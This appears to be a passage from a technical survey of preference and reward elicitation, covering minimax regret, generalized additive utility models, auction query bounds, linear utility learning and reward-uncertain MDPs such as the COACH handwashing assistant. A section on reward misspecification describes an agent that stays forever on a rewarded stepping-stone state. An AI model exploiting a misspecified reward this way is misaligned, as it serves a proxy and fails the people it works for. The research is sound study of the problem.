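| Computing time per question, optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

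Few customers would wait 83 seconds for the next question, so the researchers also tested a version of the current solution strategy that stopped computing after five seconds and used the best answer it had found. Its questions were almost as good as the full version's. The 0.1-second figure excludes the minimax calculation that the optimistic-pessimistic strategy occasionally needs to check whether it can stop.

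The halve-largest-gap strategy did poorly on the car problem because it asked about cars that don't exist. A variant that asked about the attribute levels of the available car with the most uncertain utility did much better. Another strategy, which tried to prove that the most promising option beat the second most promising, made almost no progress on either problem.

On small random problems with ten attributes, the researchers could also test every possible midpoint question and pick the one that reduced regret most on average. The current solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies came very close to this benchmark. However, the benchmark, like myopic EVOI, accounts for the effect of only the next question.

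It is hard to say how far these results beat the bound, because the papers report inconsistent sizes for the models. The 2006 article lists 435 utility parameters for the car model when describing it, but 150 when reporting the questions. The 2005 paper also lists 150. For the real estate model, the 2006 article lists 160 parameters and the 2005 paper lists 100.

Since m is at least as large as the initial regret, the formula gives at least 150 × log₂(18/2) ≈ 476 questions to take the cars from 18% to 2%, or about 1,379 with the larger parameter count. The program needed 80. For houses, the formula gives at least 300 or 480 questions to go from 40% to 5%, depending on the count, and the program needed about 120. The improvement is large with either count. But the uncertainty matters for a rule of thumb, because 160 questions about cars is roughly one per parameter with the smaller count and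 one for every three parameters with the larger.

The simulations don't directly measure how many questions additive independence saves, because some terms in the car model covered up to five attributes at once, and some in the real-estate model covered up to three. The researchers also compared strategies on problems of a given size instead of adding attributes one at a time, so the results show that large problems can be manageable, but not how quickly the number of questions grows with the number of attributes.

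The simulated users had unlimited patience and never gave a wrong answer. Answering 160 questions would take about 27 minutes at ten seconds each. Boutilier and colleagues concede that this may be too many questions for an ordinary consumer choice, but consider it more than reasonable when the stakes are high.

### Preferences without structure

The millions of questions in the table come from one particular strategy, but no strategy can avoid them when preferences are completely unstructured. Suppose a user likes one of the 1,048,576 outcomes and finds all the others equally worthless. A program that asks about one outcome at a time may have to ask about 1,048,575 of them before it can identify the one to recommend.

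Most people's preferences are more regular than this. Some of the clearest results on how much this helps come from research on auctions. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) studies an auctioneer who wants to divide n items between two bidders to maximize the bidders' combined value. Each item works like a yes-or-no attribute of the bundle a bidder receives. The auctioneer can ask a *value query*, "How much would you pay for this bundle?" The exact number in reply tells the auctioneer more than the answer to a bound query about the same bundle, so a problem that takes many value queries takes at least as many bound queries.

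For a bidder with additive values, n value queries are enough, one per item. If the second bidder's preferences are arbitrary, the auctioneer needs just one more question. It offers the items to the second bidder at prices equal to the first bidder's values and asks which ones the second would buy. The second bidder gets those items, and the first gets the rest.

Even a small exception to additivity can make the number of questions grow exponentially. Suppose the items are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and both bidders value every bundle at the sum of its items, except that each bidder has one secret bundle worth ½ more. Apart from these bonuses, every division of the items has the same total value. To find the best division, the auctioneer has to find a secret bundle, and a wrong guess only rules out the bundle guessed. Blum and colleagues show that this can take 2ⁿ − 1 value queries for n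 items, which is 1,023 for 10 items and more than a million for 20.

This lower bound applies to finding the exact optimum. With 20 items, the bundles together are worth more than a million and each bonus is worth ½, so an auctioneer who accepts a loss of 1 can divide the items at random without asking any questions. The bound likewise doesn't apply to a program that stops at a small positive regret.

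Another example, which doesn't depend on such a small difference, has n items arranged in a square. One bidder is happy with any complete row and the other with any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer can't satisfy both. The example then adds a coin flip for each item. The first bidder would also be happy with all the items that landed heads, and the second with all those that landed tails.

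A division that satisfies both bidders now exists, but the auctioneer has to find it. Any question that could reveal something new leaves out at least one item from every row, or from every column. The chance that all the omitted items went to the right bidder is at most 1 in 2^√n. On average, the auctioneer needs at least ½ × 2^√n − 2 questions, which is 510 for 100 items and 524,286 for 400. Each bidder could state these preferences as a short list of acceptable bundles, so even preferences that are quick to state can take many questions to elicit when each question is about a single bundle.

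Blum and colleagues cite a result by Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal that assumes only that bidders never value a larger bundle less than a smaller one. In the worst case, finding even an approximately best division requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items, whatever kinds of question the auctioneer asks.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for outcomes measured on several numerical objectives. When two people always prefer more of each objective to less, finding the outcome with the highest combined utility can take an amount of information exponential in the number of objectives. The paper therefore restricts its own method to linear utilities.

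The auction results also show why asking only about relevant options can save so many queries. Suppose a bidder is happy with any bundle at least as large as some secret bundle, except the secret bundle itself. With 20 items, learning this bidder's preferences exactly takes at least 167,960 value queries. But dividing the items as well as possible between two such bidders takes at most nine, because the auctioneer only has to find out how large the secret bundle is and then avoid it.

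### Linear utilities and comparisons

Much recent work uses queries that compare complete options, and it usually assumes a *linear* utility function, in which each attribute is a number and contributes that number times a weight. This is a special case of an additive function, with only one unknown per attribute. If each attribute has four named levels instead of a number, each level becomes a yes-or-no feature with its own weight, so ten attributes have 40 unknowns, the same number as a general additive function.

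A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of comparison questions. Suppose the program must estimate d weights to within ε. The number of weightings that differ by more than this grows roughly like (1/ε)^(d−1). In the model that Zilberstein and colleagues use, the user can prefer the first option, prefer the second or call them equal. With three possible answers, each question leaves at least a third of the candidate weightings in the worst case, so every strategy needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions in that case.

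*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes a method that comes close to this limit. The weights add up to 1, so only d − 1 of them are free. The method runs a binary search along each free direction, constructing the pairs of options to compare.

Suppose there are two attributes, comfort and speed, both measured from 0 to 1. The user first chooses between a full improvement in comfort and a full improvement in speed. If the user chooses comfort, its weight is above ½. The user then chooses between a third of the improvement in comfort and the full improvement in speed. If the user still chooses comfort, its weight is more than three times that of speed, so it is above ¾.

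The search continues until the weights lie in a box so small that its center is within ε of the true weights. The number of questions grows in proportion to d log(√d/ε), where d is the number of attributes. If every question cuts the remaining range exactly in half, 54 questions are enough for 10 weights and 114 for 20, with ε = 0.05. For linear utilities, the growth is therefore known to be proportional to the number of attributes, apart from a logarithmic factor.

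That result depends on the program choosing the pairs. Ge and colleagues show that if it doesn't choose them, no number of correct answers is guaranteed to reveal the weights. For example, if one flight in every pair is faster, cheaper and more comfortable than the other, all travellers give the same answers. A program could predict further answers of this kind perfectly and still have no information about how anyone trades speed against price.

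The polyhedral methods from marketing research also choose their own pairs, but for two decades nobody had proved how fast the deterministic versions converge. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) prove a convergence rate for a modified version, assuming error-free answers. Their method finds the smallest ball that contains all the weightings still possible, then asks a round of questions that cut through its center at right angles to one another. With N attributes, each round has N − 1 questions and shrinks the set of possible weightings by at least a fixed factor.

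Mathematicians call this linear convergence, but the number of questions doesn't necessarily grow linearly with the number of attributes. The surviving weightings lie in one corner of the old ball. In N − 1 dimensions, the smallest ball containing such a corner can have a radius up to √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times the old one. For ten attributes the factor is 0.94, so on this geometry alone it could take 12 rounds, or 108 questions, to be sure of halving the radius. In numerical experiments, the method converged about as well as the standard polyhedral method.

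A method with a poor worst-case bound can still work well in practice. Zilberstein and colleagues combine a fast method that has no advance guarantee with a slower method that has one. The slower method's bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of weights. In simulations, the combination needed about as many questions as the method of Ge and colleagues, and its error was 30% lower when answers were noisy. Zilberstein and colleagues then asked participants to compare the overall results of heart-transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. Participants answered an average of about 40 questions each.

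When answers are noisy, the number of questions needed also depends on how close the options are in value. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a program that has to work out which option people prefer in every pair on a fixed list. Their program concentrates on pairs where it is still unclear which option is better. Standard designs instead select the pairs whose difference in value is most uncertain, even though such a difference needs no further questions if it is clearly positive. In Zhao and Jun's analysis, halving the difference between two options roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which is better, so two problems with the same number of attributes can need very different numbers of questions.

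A program can also save questions if most attributes don't matter to the user. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025), each question shows only a few attributes, and the user can reply that none of them matters. That answer sets all the displayed weights to zero. Suppose a catalog has 100 attributes, a buyer cares about three, and each question shows five. Twenty questions cover the whole list and leave at most 15 attributes to examine further. The number of questions still grows with the length of the list, but the program needs to measure only a few weights precisely. As with any local query, users have to assume that the attributes they can't see are the same for both options.

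## Attributes that interact, 2004–2008

Merging attributes handles interactions but requires many more numbers. Putting class, duration and delay into one group raised the flight model from 11 numbers to 75, although the traveller may only feel that class matters more on long flights and that delay matters more on short ones. Neither preference links class to delay, so a model with one table for class and duration and another for duration and delay can represent both with only 35 numbers.

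The two tables overlap, because duration is in both. *Generalized additive independence* (GAI) is the condition that allows this. It starts from a list of groups of attributes, which may overlap, and requires the person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group. It holds if, and only if, utility is a sum with one term per group:

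u(x) = u₁(x_I₁) + u₂(x_I₂) + … + u_m(x_I_m)

Here x_I₁ stands for the levels of the attributes in group I₁, and so on for all m groups. A group together with its term is a *factor*. For the flights, the sum is

u = u₁(class, duration) + u₂(duration, delay) + u₃(connections).

If every group has one attribute, this is the additive model. If a single group contains all the attributes, it is the full table.

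A coin flip can test whether class and delay really need no table of their own. Suppose every flight takes twelve hours:

- Heads, business class and on time. Tails, coach and late.
- Heads, business class and late. Tails, coach and on time.

In both lotteries the flight is long, with even chances of business or coach and even chances of arriving on time or late. Under the sum above, the traveller must be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks a good seat makes up for a late arrival will prefer the second lottery, so their model needs another factor.

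Fishburn worked out this condition in 1967 and called it "interdependent value additivity". It was so little known that when Bacchus and Grove introduced it under its present name in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995), they remarked that they had not seen it defined before.

GAI can also represent preferences that the multiplicative and multilinear forms cannot. Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, give the example of a diner who likes lamb with red wine best, is indifferent between lamb with white wine and a vegetable dish with either wine, and likes beef least. In the multilinear form, changing the wine can only rescale and shift the values of the dishes. Since lamb and vegetables are equally good with white wine, they would have to be equally good with red, but this diner prefers lamb with red. A table with one entry for each combination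 of dish and wine doesn't have this restriction.

### Drawing the interactions

Bacchus and Grove used a diagram to show which attributes interact. Each attribute is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the person cares how those two attributes are combined even when all the others are fixed. For the flights, lines join class to duration and duration to delay, and connections has no lines. Bacchus and Grove proved that utility is a sum with one term for each set of attributes that are all joined to one another, counting only sets to which no other attribute can be added.

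Each missing line is a claim about only two attributes, which a person can judge by considering a coin flip like the one above. Bacchus and Grove thought it was probably unreasonable to look for GAI directly. But the diagram misses some structure. If utility is f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), lines join all three attributes, and the diagram shows one group of three. With ten levels per attribute, that group needs a table of 1,000 entries, although three tables of 100 entries each would be enough.

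The UCP-networks that Boutilier and colleagues proposed in 2001 use arrows instead of lines. Each attribute has a table of values that depends on the levels of its parents, the attributes with arrows pointing to it. Moving an attribute to a better level must gain at least as much in its own table as it could lose in its children's tables. A program can then find the best outcome quickly by working from parents to children and picking the best level for each attribute. In a general GAI model, this search can take far longer.

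The extra requirement rules out some ordinary preferences. Gonzales and Perny describe a diner who prefers red wine with stew and white wine with fish, and who prefers stew if the wine is red and fish if it is white. Wine and dish each depend on the other, so neither can be the other's parent. Boutilier and his co-authors would merge the two into one attribute, which works as long as the merged groups stay small.

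### Why a local question can have no answer

When factors overlap, the numbers in their tables don't have a fixed meaning. Take the traveller who dislikes coach on long flights. Suppose a late arrival costs this traveller 0.35 after a short flight, when they usually have a meeting the same day, and 0.10 after a long one, when they keep the day free. With connections fixed, here are two ways to write down the same preferences:

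| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Class and duration** | | |
| Business, short | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Coach, short | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Business, long | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coach, long | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Duration and delay** | | |
| Short, on time | 0 | 0.50 |
| Short, late | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| Long, on time | 0 | 0 |
| Long, late | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Version B subtracts 0.50 from every short-flight entry in the class table and adds it to every short-flight entry in the delay table, so each trip keeps the same total. For example, a punctual short flight in business class is 0.80 + 0 in version A and 0.30 + 0.50 in version B. The traveller's choices therefore couldn't show which version is right. Yet a short business flight scores higher than a long one in version A's class table and lower in version B's.

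There is therefore no correct answer when a program asks whether the entry for a short business flight is at least 0.5. Asking the traveller to choose between two flights doesn't help unless the program specifies whether they are late. In business class, this traveller prefers a short flight to a long one if both are on time (0.80 against 0.60), but prefers the long one if both are late (0.50 against 0.45).

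The problem remains even if the traveller's ranking never changes. In a numerical example by Gonzales and Perny, a person always ranks the three levels of one attribute in the same order. But the probability that makes the middle level as good as a gamble on the other two is 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on the level of a second attribute.

In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007), Darius Braziunas and Boutilier say that earlier regret-based work on GAI models ignored this problem. That work includes the car-rental tests Boutilier and colleagues published in 2006. The simulated users in those tests could answer because the computer stored a number for every entry, but a real customer doesn't have those numbers.

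### Holding the neighbors fixed

Braziunas and Boutilier had found a way round the problem in 2005. For the traveller above, it works like this:

1. **Choose a reference outcome.** Any familiar trip will do, such as a punctual short flight in coach with one connection.
2. **Find each factor's *conditioning set*.** This contains every attribute outside the factor that shares some other factor with an attribute inside it. For class and duration, it contains only delay. For duration and delay, it contains only class.
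3. **Ask local questions with the conditioning set at its reference levels.** "Assume the flight is on time. Would you rather have a long flight in business class, or a 60% chance of a short flight in business class and a 40% chance of a long flight in coach?" The best combination in the factor scores 1 and the worst 0. The traveller's answers put the long business flight at 0.5 and the short coach flight at 0.875.
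4. **Ask about two complete outcomes per factor.** These *anchors* have the factor at its best and at its worst, with everything else at the reference levels. For class and duration, their utilities are 0.80 and 0.40. For duration and delay, they are 0.75 and 0.30.
5. **Convert the local scores to utilities.** A punctual long flight in business class is worth 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.60.

The program can now calculate the utility of trips it never asked about:

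u(class, duration, delay) = u(class, duration, on time) + u(coach, duration, delay) − u(coach, duration, on time)

The program must subtract the last term because the other two both count duration. For a late long flight in business class, the sum is 0.60 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.50, which is correct. If three factors overlap, the program adds their utilities, subtracts the utility of what each pair shares, and adds back the utility of what all three share.

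The questions in step 3 have definite answers because they specify everything relevant. With delay fixed, the delay table can vary only with duration, which each question specifies. Connections contribute the same amount to both options, so they cancel and can be left out. The answers are the same under versions A and B because each one is a choice between whole trips.

The number of anchor questions is modest. The car-rental model has 13 factors, so it requires the utilities of 26 complete cars, while an additive model with a familiar car as the reference requires up to 52.

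Local questions can still involve many attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate their method with seven attributes in five factors. The largest factor has four attributes, and its conditioning set contains the other three, so a local question about that factor has to specify all seven. Braziunas and Boutilier cite research suggesting that people can meaningfully compare options with no more than five or six attributes.

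### Asking about complete outcomes instead

Gonzales and Perny had published a different procedure a year earlier. They draw a network with one node per factor and links between factors that overlap. The program starts with a factor at the edge of the network, measures all its entries, removes it, and moves on to the next. Every question involves gambles over complete outcomes, but most attributes have the same level across the outcomes in a question, so they expected the questions to stay fairly simple.

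They chose complete outcomes because answers about only some of the attributes are hard to interpret, as their example with the three probabilities is meant to show. This is a good objection to a question that mentions one attribute and leaves the rest open, but it doesn't apply to Braziunas and Boutilier's questions. In the same example, stating the level of the second attribute is enough to determine the probability, whatever the levels of the other two.

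The methods are about equally good for three or four attributes. But if a rental car has 26 attributes, a customer would have to read all 26 to answer each of Gonzales and Perny's questions, even if only two or three varied.

Their procedure also works best if the network has no loops. If four attributes interact in a ring (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1), the program breaks the loop by merging the four pairs into two groups of three attributes. With four levels per attribute, this doubles the table entries from 64 to 128, although the program can compute some of them from earlier answers.

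### The price of larger factors

If m factors each contain s attributes with k levels, their tables have m × kˢ entries in total. Adding another factor of the same size adds kˢ entries, and adding an attribute to every factor multiplies the total by k. The table below gives the counts for ten attributes with four levels each. The last column applies the formula from the previous section, again with a total uncertainty of 1 and a target regret of 0.05, so it is only a rough guide.

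| Factors | Number of factors | Table entries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 10 | 40 | 173 |
| Neighboring pairs (1–2, 2–3, …) | 9 | 144 | 622 |
| Neighboring triples (1–2–3, 2–3–4, …) | 8 | 512 | 2,213 |
| Every possible pair | 45 | 720 | 3,112 |
| Every possible triple | 120 | 7,680 | 33,192 |
| All ten together | 1 | 1,048,576 | 4.5 million |

Overlaps make some entries redundant. The neighboring pairs, for example, have 144 entries but only 110 free numbers. Even so, the triples show why Gonzales and Perny consider it unreasonable to elicit terms with more than three attributes.

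A model doesn't have to include every group of a given size. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a penalty of 10 if the first three occur together. Assigning a value to every feature, pair and triple takes 14 numbers, but a model with only the four features and that one triple has five and ranks the options in the same order.

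### What the simulations found

Braziunas and Boutilier tested their local questions on the car-rental problem in 2005. The model had 378 utility parameters, and no factor had more than five attributes. The program chose each question in about a second by myopic EVOI, using rough starting probabilities for the local values. After 50 questions, the gap between the recommended car and the best one had shrunk by at least half. Questions picked at random cut the gap by at most 20%, even after 100 questions.

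How much those 50 questions helped depended on the starting probabilities. The first recommendation was slightly more than 2% worse than the best car when these were informative, and about 13% worse when they were uniform. After 20 to 30 questions on average, the EVOI of every question fell to zero and the program began choosing questions at random, so most of the improvement probably came from the early questions.

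The 2005 test took the utilities of all the anchors as given, though these are the hardest numbers to get from a real customer. The 2007 paper dropped that assumption and used minimax regret. Its program had four types of query: bound and comparison queries about local combinations, and the same two about anchors. It chose among them with a version of the current solution strategy, querying whichever parameter seemed likely to reduce regret most.

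In the car-rental problem, regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even with some strategies that asked only local questions. The researchers also used a database of 186 apartments with eight attributes, five factors and 156 parameters. Local comparison queries, the easiest type to answer, worked well for about the first ten questions but then fell behind. Only strategies that included anchor questions reduced regret to zero, because local answers don't determine the factors' weights.

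Forty questions would be reasonable for a patient customer. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* suggests a typical limit of 20 minutes for a session with a recommendation program, which allows 120 questions at ten seconds each. But all the customers in these tests were simulated and answered without mistakes. Braziunas and Boutilier tried the approach on real people only later, in the UTPREF study. Neither paper compares a GAI model with an additive one for the same users, so the results show that a program can question people about a model with interactions, but not how much better its recommendations become.

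### Who decides which attributes interact

Every method described so far needs the list of factors before the first question. In 2001 Boutilier and his co-authors expected that users could supply the structure of a UCP-network without much difficulty. In 2007 Braziunas and Boutilier still took the factors as given and listed ways of eliciting them as future work.

Users may well know that duration affects how much they care about class, but being sure that two attributes don't interact is much harder. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and leaving out the line between two of them means claiming that they don't interact for any combination of the other eight. If each attribute has four levels, those eight have 65,536 combinations, so an analyst can only spot-check a few.

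A program can also learn the factors from data. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, split a utility function into the effects of single attributes and the extra effects of groups, then look for a version with as few groups as possible. This produces both the factors and their tables, but it needs examples of preferences, and a new customer has given none. A company could learn the factors from past customers and ask new ones only for the numbers, but the model couldn't represent a new customer's preferences if they involved an unusual interaction between attributes.

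### When the program adds anyway

Factors are hard to find and take a lot of effort to measure, so a designer may prefer to assume that attributes don't interact. *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* calls additive models "often overly restrictive" but says that generalized additive independence (GAI) makes elicitation much more complex.

According to Boutilier and colleagues' paper on UCP-networks, leaving out a term can't change the comparison between two options by more than the term's range, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The best additive approximation to the traveller's class and duration table is wrong by 0.0375 for each combination, too high for two and too low for the others, so the missing term has a range of 0.075. If this is the only interaction and one ticket leads all the others by at least 0.075 in the additive model, that ticket really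 is the best.

The limit is less useful when there are many interactions, because the ranges add up. With nine interactions of this size, a ticket would need a lead of 0.675 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors will often partly cancel, but confirming this requires measuring them.

Additive models do worst when an option is excellent in one respect and terrible in another. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (2025) considers cancer trials that choose a dose by weighing efficacy against toxicity, which may interact. Suppose both attributes have scores from 0 to 1, with a high toxicity score meaning few side effects, and the patient's true utility is

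0.2 × efficacy + 0.2 × toxicity + 0.6 × efficacy × toxicity.

A strong dose that scores 1 for efficacy and 0 for toxicity has a utility of 0.20, while a moderate dose that scores 0.45 for both has a utility of about 0.30. An additive model with equal weights gives the strong dose 0.50 and the moderate one 0.45, so it ranks the strong dose higher even though its utility is lower.

Asking more questions doesn't correct this kind of error, because no additive function matches the person's preferences. Minimax regret can fall to zero for the wrong option, since the true utility function was never in the feasible set. The problem may show up as a set of answers that no additive function fits. For example, the traveller who dislikes coach on long flights will say that business class is worth at least 0.15 more than coach on a long flight but not on a short one. But a program that assumes additivity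 has no need to ask about class for both kinds of flight, so the error may go undetected.

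## Eliciting the reward function of an agent that acts over time, 2009–2011

A booking program makes one choice, but other systems act repeatedly, and each action affects what they can do next. One example is COACH, which guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. When the person stalls, COACH can wait, give a prompt or call a caregiver, and if the person stalls again, it has to choose again.

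The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A designer can estimate the probabilities by watching the system run, but the rewards depend on what its users want. Research on reinforcement learning often assumes that the agent can observe its reward, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* calls "a convenient fiction". That paper, which Kevin Regan and Boutilier first presented in 2009, extends minimax regret to MDPs in which the program knows only limits on the rewards.

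### Counting visits

A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. Its *visitation frequency* f(s, a) is the expected number of times that it will be in state s and take action a, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is

V = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

A policy's value has the same form as expected utility, with visits in place of probabilities and rewards in place of utilities, so the definitions of regret barely change. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how much more value the best policy for that function would collect. The program again minimizes maximum regret, but it now recommends a policy.

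Suppose someone has stopped halfway through washing their hands. A prompt gets them going again half of the time, and a caregiver always does. The designer knows only that each prompt costs between 1 and 4 points and each call between 3 and 7. Ignoring discounting, three possible policies are:

| Policy | Expected prompts | Expected calls | Cost | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt until it works | 2 | 0 | 2 to 8 | 5 |
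| Prompt once, then call | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Call at once | 0 | 1 | 3 to 7 | 5 |

All three policies get the hands washed, so the reward for finishing doesn't affect the comparison. The middle policy is the best compromise. If the penalty is 1 for a prompt and 7 for a call, its total penalty is 4.5, compared with 2 for constant prompting. If the penalty is 4 for a prompt and 3 for a call, its total is 5.5, compared with 3 for an immediate call. Unlike a traveller, who can't buy half of each ticket, an agent that acts over time can hedge by trying one action and then another.

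### What a state is worth and what it leads to

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why rewards are hard to specify. People struggle to put exact numbers on their preferences, and a reward function needs many numbers, one for every combination of state and action. These two difficulties also apply to utilities. The third is that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, because a state can seem good when it only makes good states reachable.

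For example, the goal of handwashing is clean hands, but a caregiver may well say that it is good for the person to have soapy hands, because soaping comes before rinsing. If the designer then enters a positive reward for every step spent with soapy hands, the program is rewarded for keeping the person soaping.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do with three states:

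- a common state with reward 0, which the agent can leave only with a small probability at each step
- a stepping stone with reward −1, where the agent can stay or move on
- a goal with a large reward, after which the agent goes back to the common state

Suppose the probability of leaving the common state is 0.01 per step and the goal is worth 100 points. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads to the goal. A full round then appears to earn 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and his co-authors prove that any fixed degree of such confusion of means with ends, however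 slight, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit the best states but can easily stay in a poor one that leads to them.

The same confusion can arise when a program learns rewards from comparisons. A common method assumes that people choose between two short stretches of behavior by adding up the rewards in each. If people also consider where each stretch ends, the method can learn the wrong rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between single steps, the method then recovers the long-term value of each state instead of its reward.

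People seem to consider more than the sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on regret, meaning how far a stretch of behavior falls short of the best possible, describes human choices better than one based on that sum. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that a program that treats such choices as based on sums of rewards actually learns a score for how far each action falls short of the best one available. If the scores are perfect, this mistake is harmless at first, because the best action in every state scores zero and the others score less. But the scores depend on what each action leads to, so they can mislead the agent if the environment changes.

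Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method doesn't deal with the confusion, because a bound query, "Is r(s, a) at least b?", asks about the quantity that people find hard to separate from its consequences. Even when the question is a standard gamble, the person has to imagine that whatever happens next is the same either way.

### Asking about the rewards that count

The 2009 paper tests two query rules from the work on single choices. The halve-largest-gap rule is unchanged. The current-solution rule now multiplies the width of each reward's interval by the number of visits to that state and action under the recommended policy or the adversary's, whichever is greater. Under this rule, the next query is about the reward with the largest product.

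In the hand-washing example, the interval is 3 points wide for prompts and 4 for calls, so halve largest gap selects a question about calls. The recommended policy uses an average of one prompt and half a call. Suppose the adversary's policy is to prompt until it works, which takes two prompts. The products are then 2 × 3 = 6 for prompts and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for calls, so current solution selects the question of whether a prompt costs more than 2.5 points. Either answer cuts minimax regret from 2.5 to about 1.4, if the policy may randomize, while the question about calls would cut it only to about 1.9. But current solution can also select the less useful question. Calling at once would cause the recommended policy just as much regret, and if the adversary had picked that policy, current solution would have selected the question about calls too.

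Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The current solution rule reduced minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. It had usually found a near-optimal policy before the 50th question and needed the rest to prove it. According to slides for a research proposal by Regan, also titled *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, the halve largest gap rule needed about twice as many questions.

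At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total length, compared with 16% under halve largest gap. The program had asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few. It could leave most of the reward function unknown because neither the recommended policy nor any serious alternative depended much on it.

The second test was in autonomic computing, where a program divides computing resources among servers as demand changes. With two servers, three units of resource and three levels of demand, the model had 90 states and ten actions, and so 900 rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 107 of the rewards. In this application servers answer the questions, and each answer takes a lot of optimization and simulation, so asking fewer questions is useful. But the test doesn't show whether a person could answer them.

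The researchers also tried maximin in both tests, but its questions were less useful. In the random MDPs, after the first few questions, the regret-based program had better worst-case values than the programs that maximized worst-case value.

### Finding the worst case

If the rewards are known, a program can solve an MDP efficiently by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. It can't compute minimax regret this way, because treating each step separately would let the adversary use a different reward function at every step, although the user has only one. Regan and Boutilier therefore reused constraint generation, but the search for the worst rival policy now needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action.

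Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. One source of difficulty is the number of reward functions to check. The worst one is always at a corner of the feasible set, and a set with 50 separate intervals has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. If only a few reward functions were possible, one linear program would be enough.

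Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that if the transition probabilities are also uncertain and the policy can't randomize, minimizing maximum regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of MDPs. They consider cases where the uncertainty is resolved shortly before the agent acts. For example, a rescue team can prepare a few policies and pick one when it learns which roads are blocked. In their tests, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to near zero.

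As a shortcut, the 2009 paper dropped the requirement that the yes-or-no variables be whole numbers. The error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, but the approximation can only underestimate regret, so a program that uses it to decide when to stop may stop too early. The autonomic computing test used this approximation.

Regan and Boutilier found a better shortcut in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010). The adversary needs only policies that are best under at least one feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier call these policies *nondominated*, though decision analysts call such options potentially optimal. If the program has a list of these policies, it can find the worst rival by solving one small linear program for each.

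The length of the list depends much more on the number of reward parameters than on the number of states. With rewards that depended on two yes-or-no attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average length from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states, going from two reward parameters to eight raised it from 2 to 6,116. A partial list is often enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies kept the error in minimax regret below 2%, and each regret calculation took less than 0.4 seconds on average. Finding those policies took almost two hours, but the program could do this before the user arrived.

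### Rewards that add up

Each reward parameter can require more questions and also lengthens the list of policies. Additive independence reduces the number of parameters. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011) developed ways of choosing questions when the reward is a sum of one term per attribute, and exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies. It evaluated these methods in autonomic computing and assistive technology.

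A simplified version of COACH shows how much such a sum can save. In Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, the state records how many of 14 steps the person has completed, how long the current step has taken and whether a prompt has already failed. The system can do nothing, give one of five levels of prompt or call the caregiver. The reward is a sum of four terms:

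- a large reward for finishing the task
- a small reward for each step completed
- a penalty that depends on the delay
- a penalty that depends on the prompt or call

The model has 3,012 combinations of state and action but only 12 reward parameters. Asking one question about every combination, at ten seconds per question, would take more than eight hours. With the additive reward, the program found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, or ten minutes. About 12 questions reduced the guaranteed limit on regret to 20% of its initial value.

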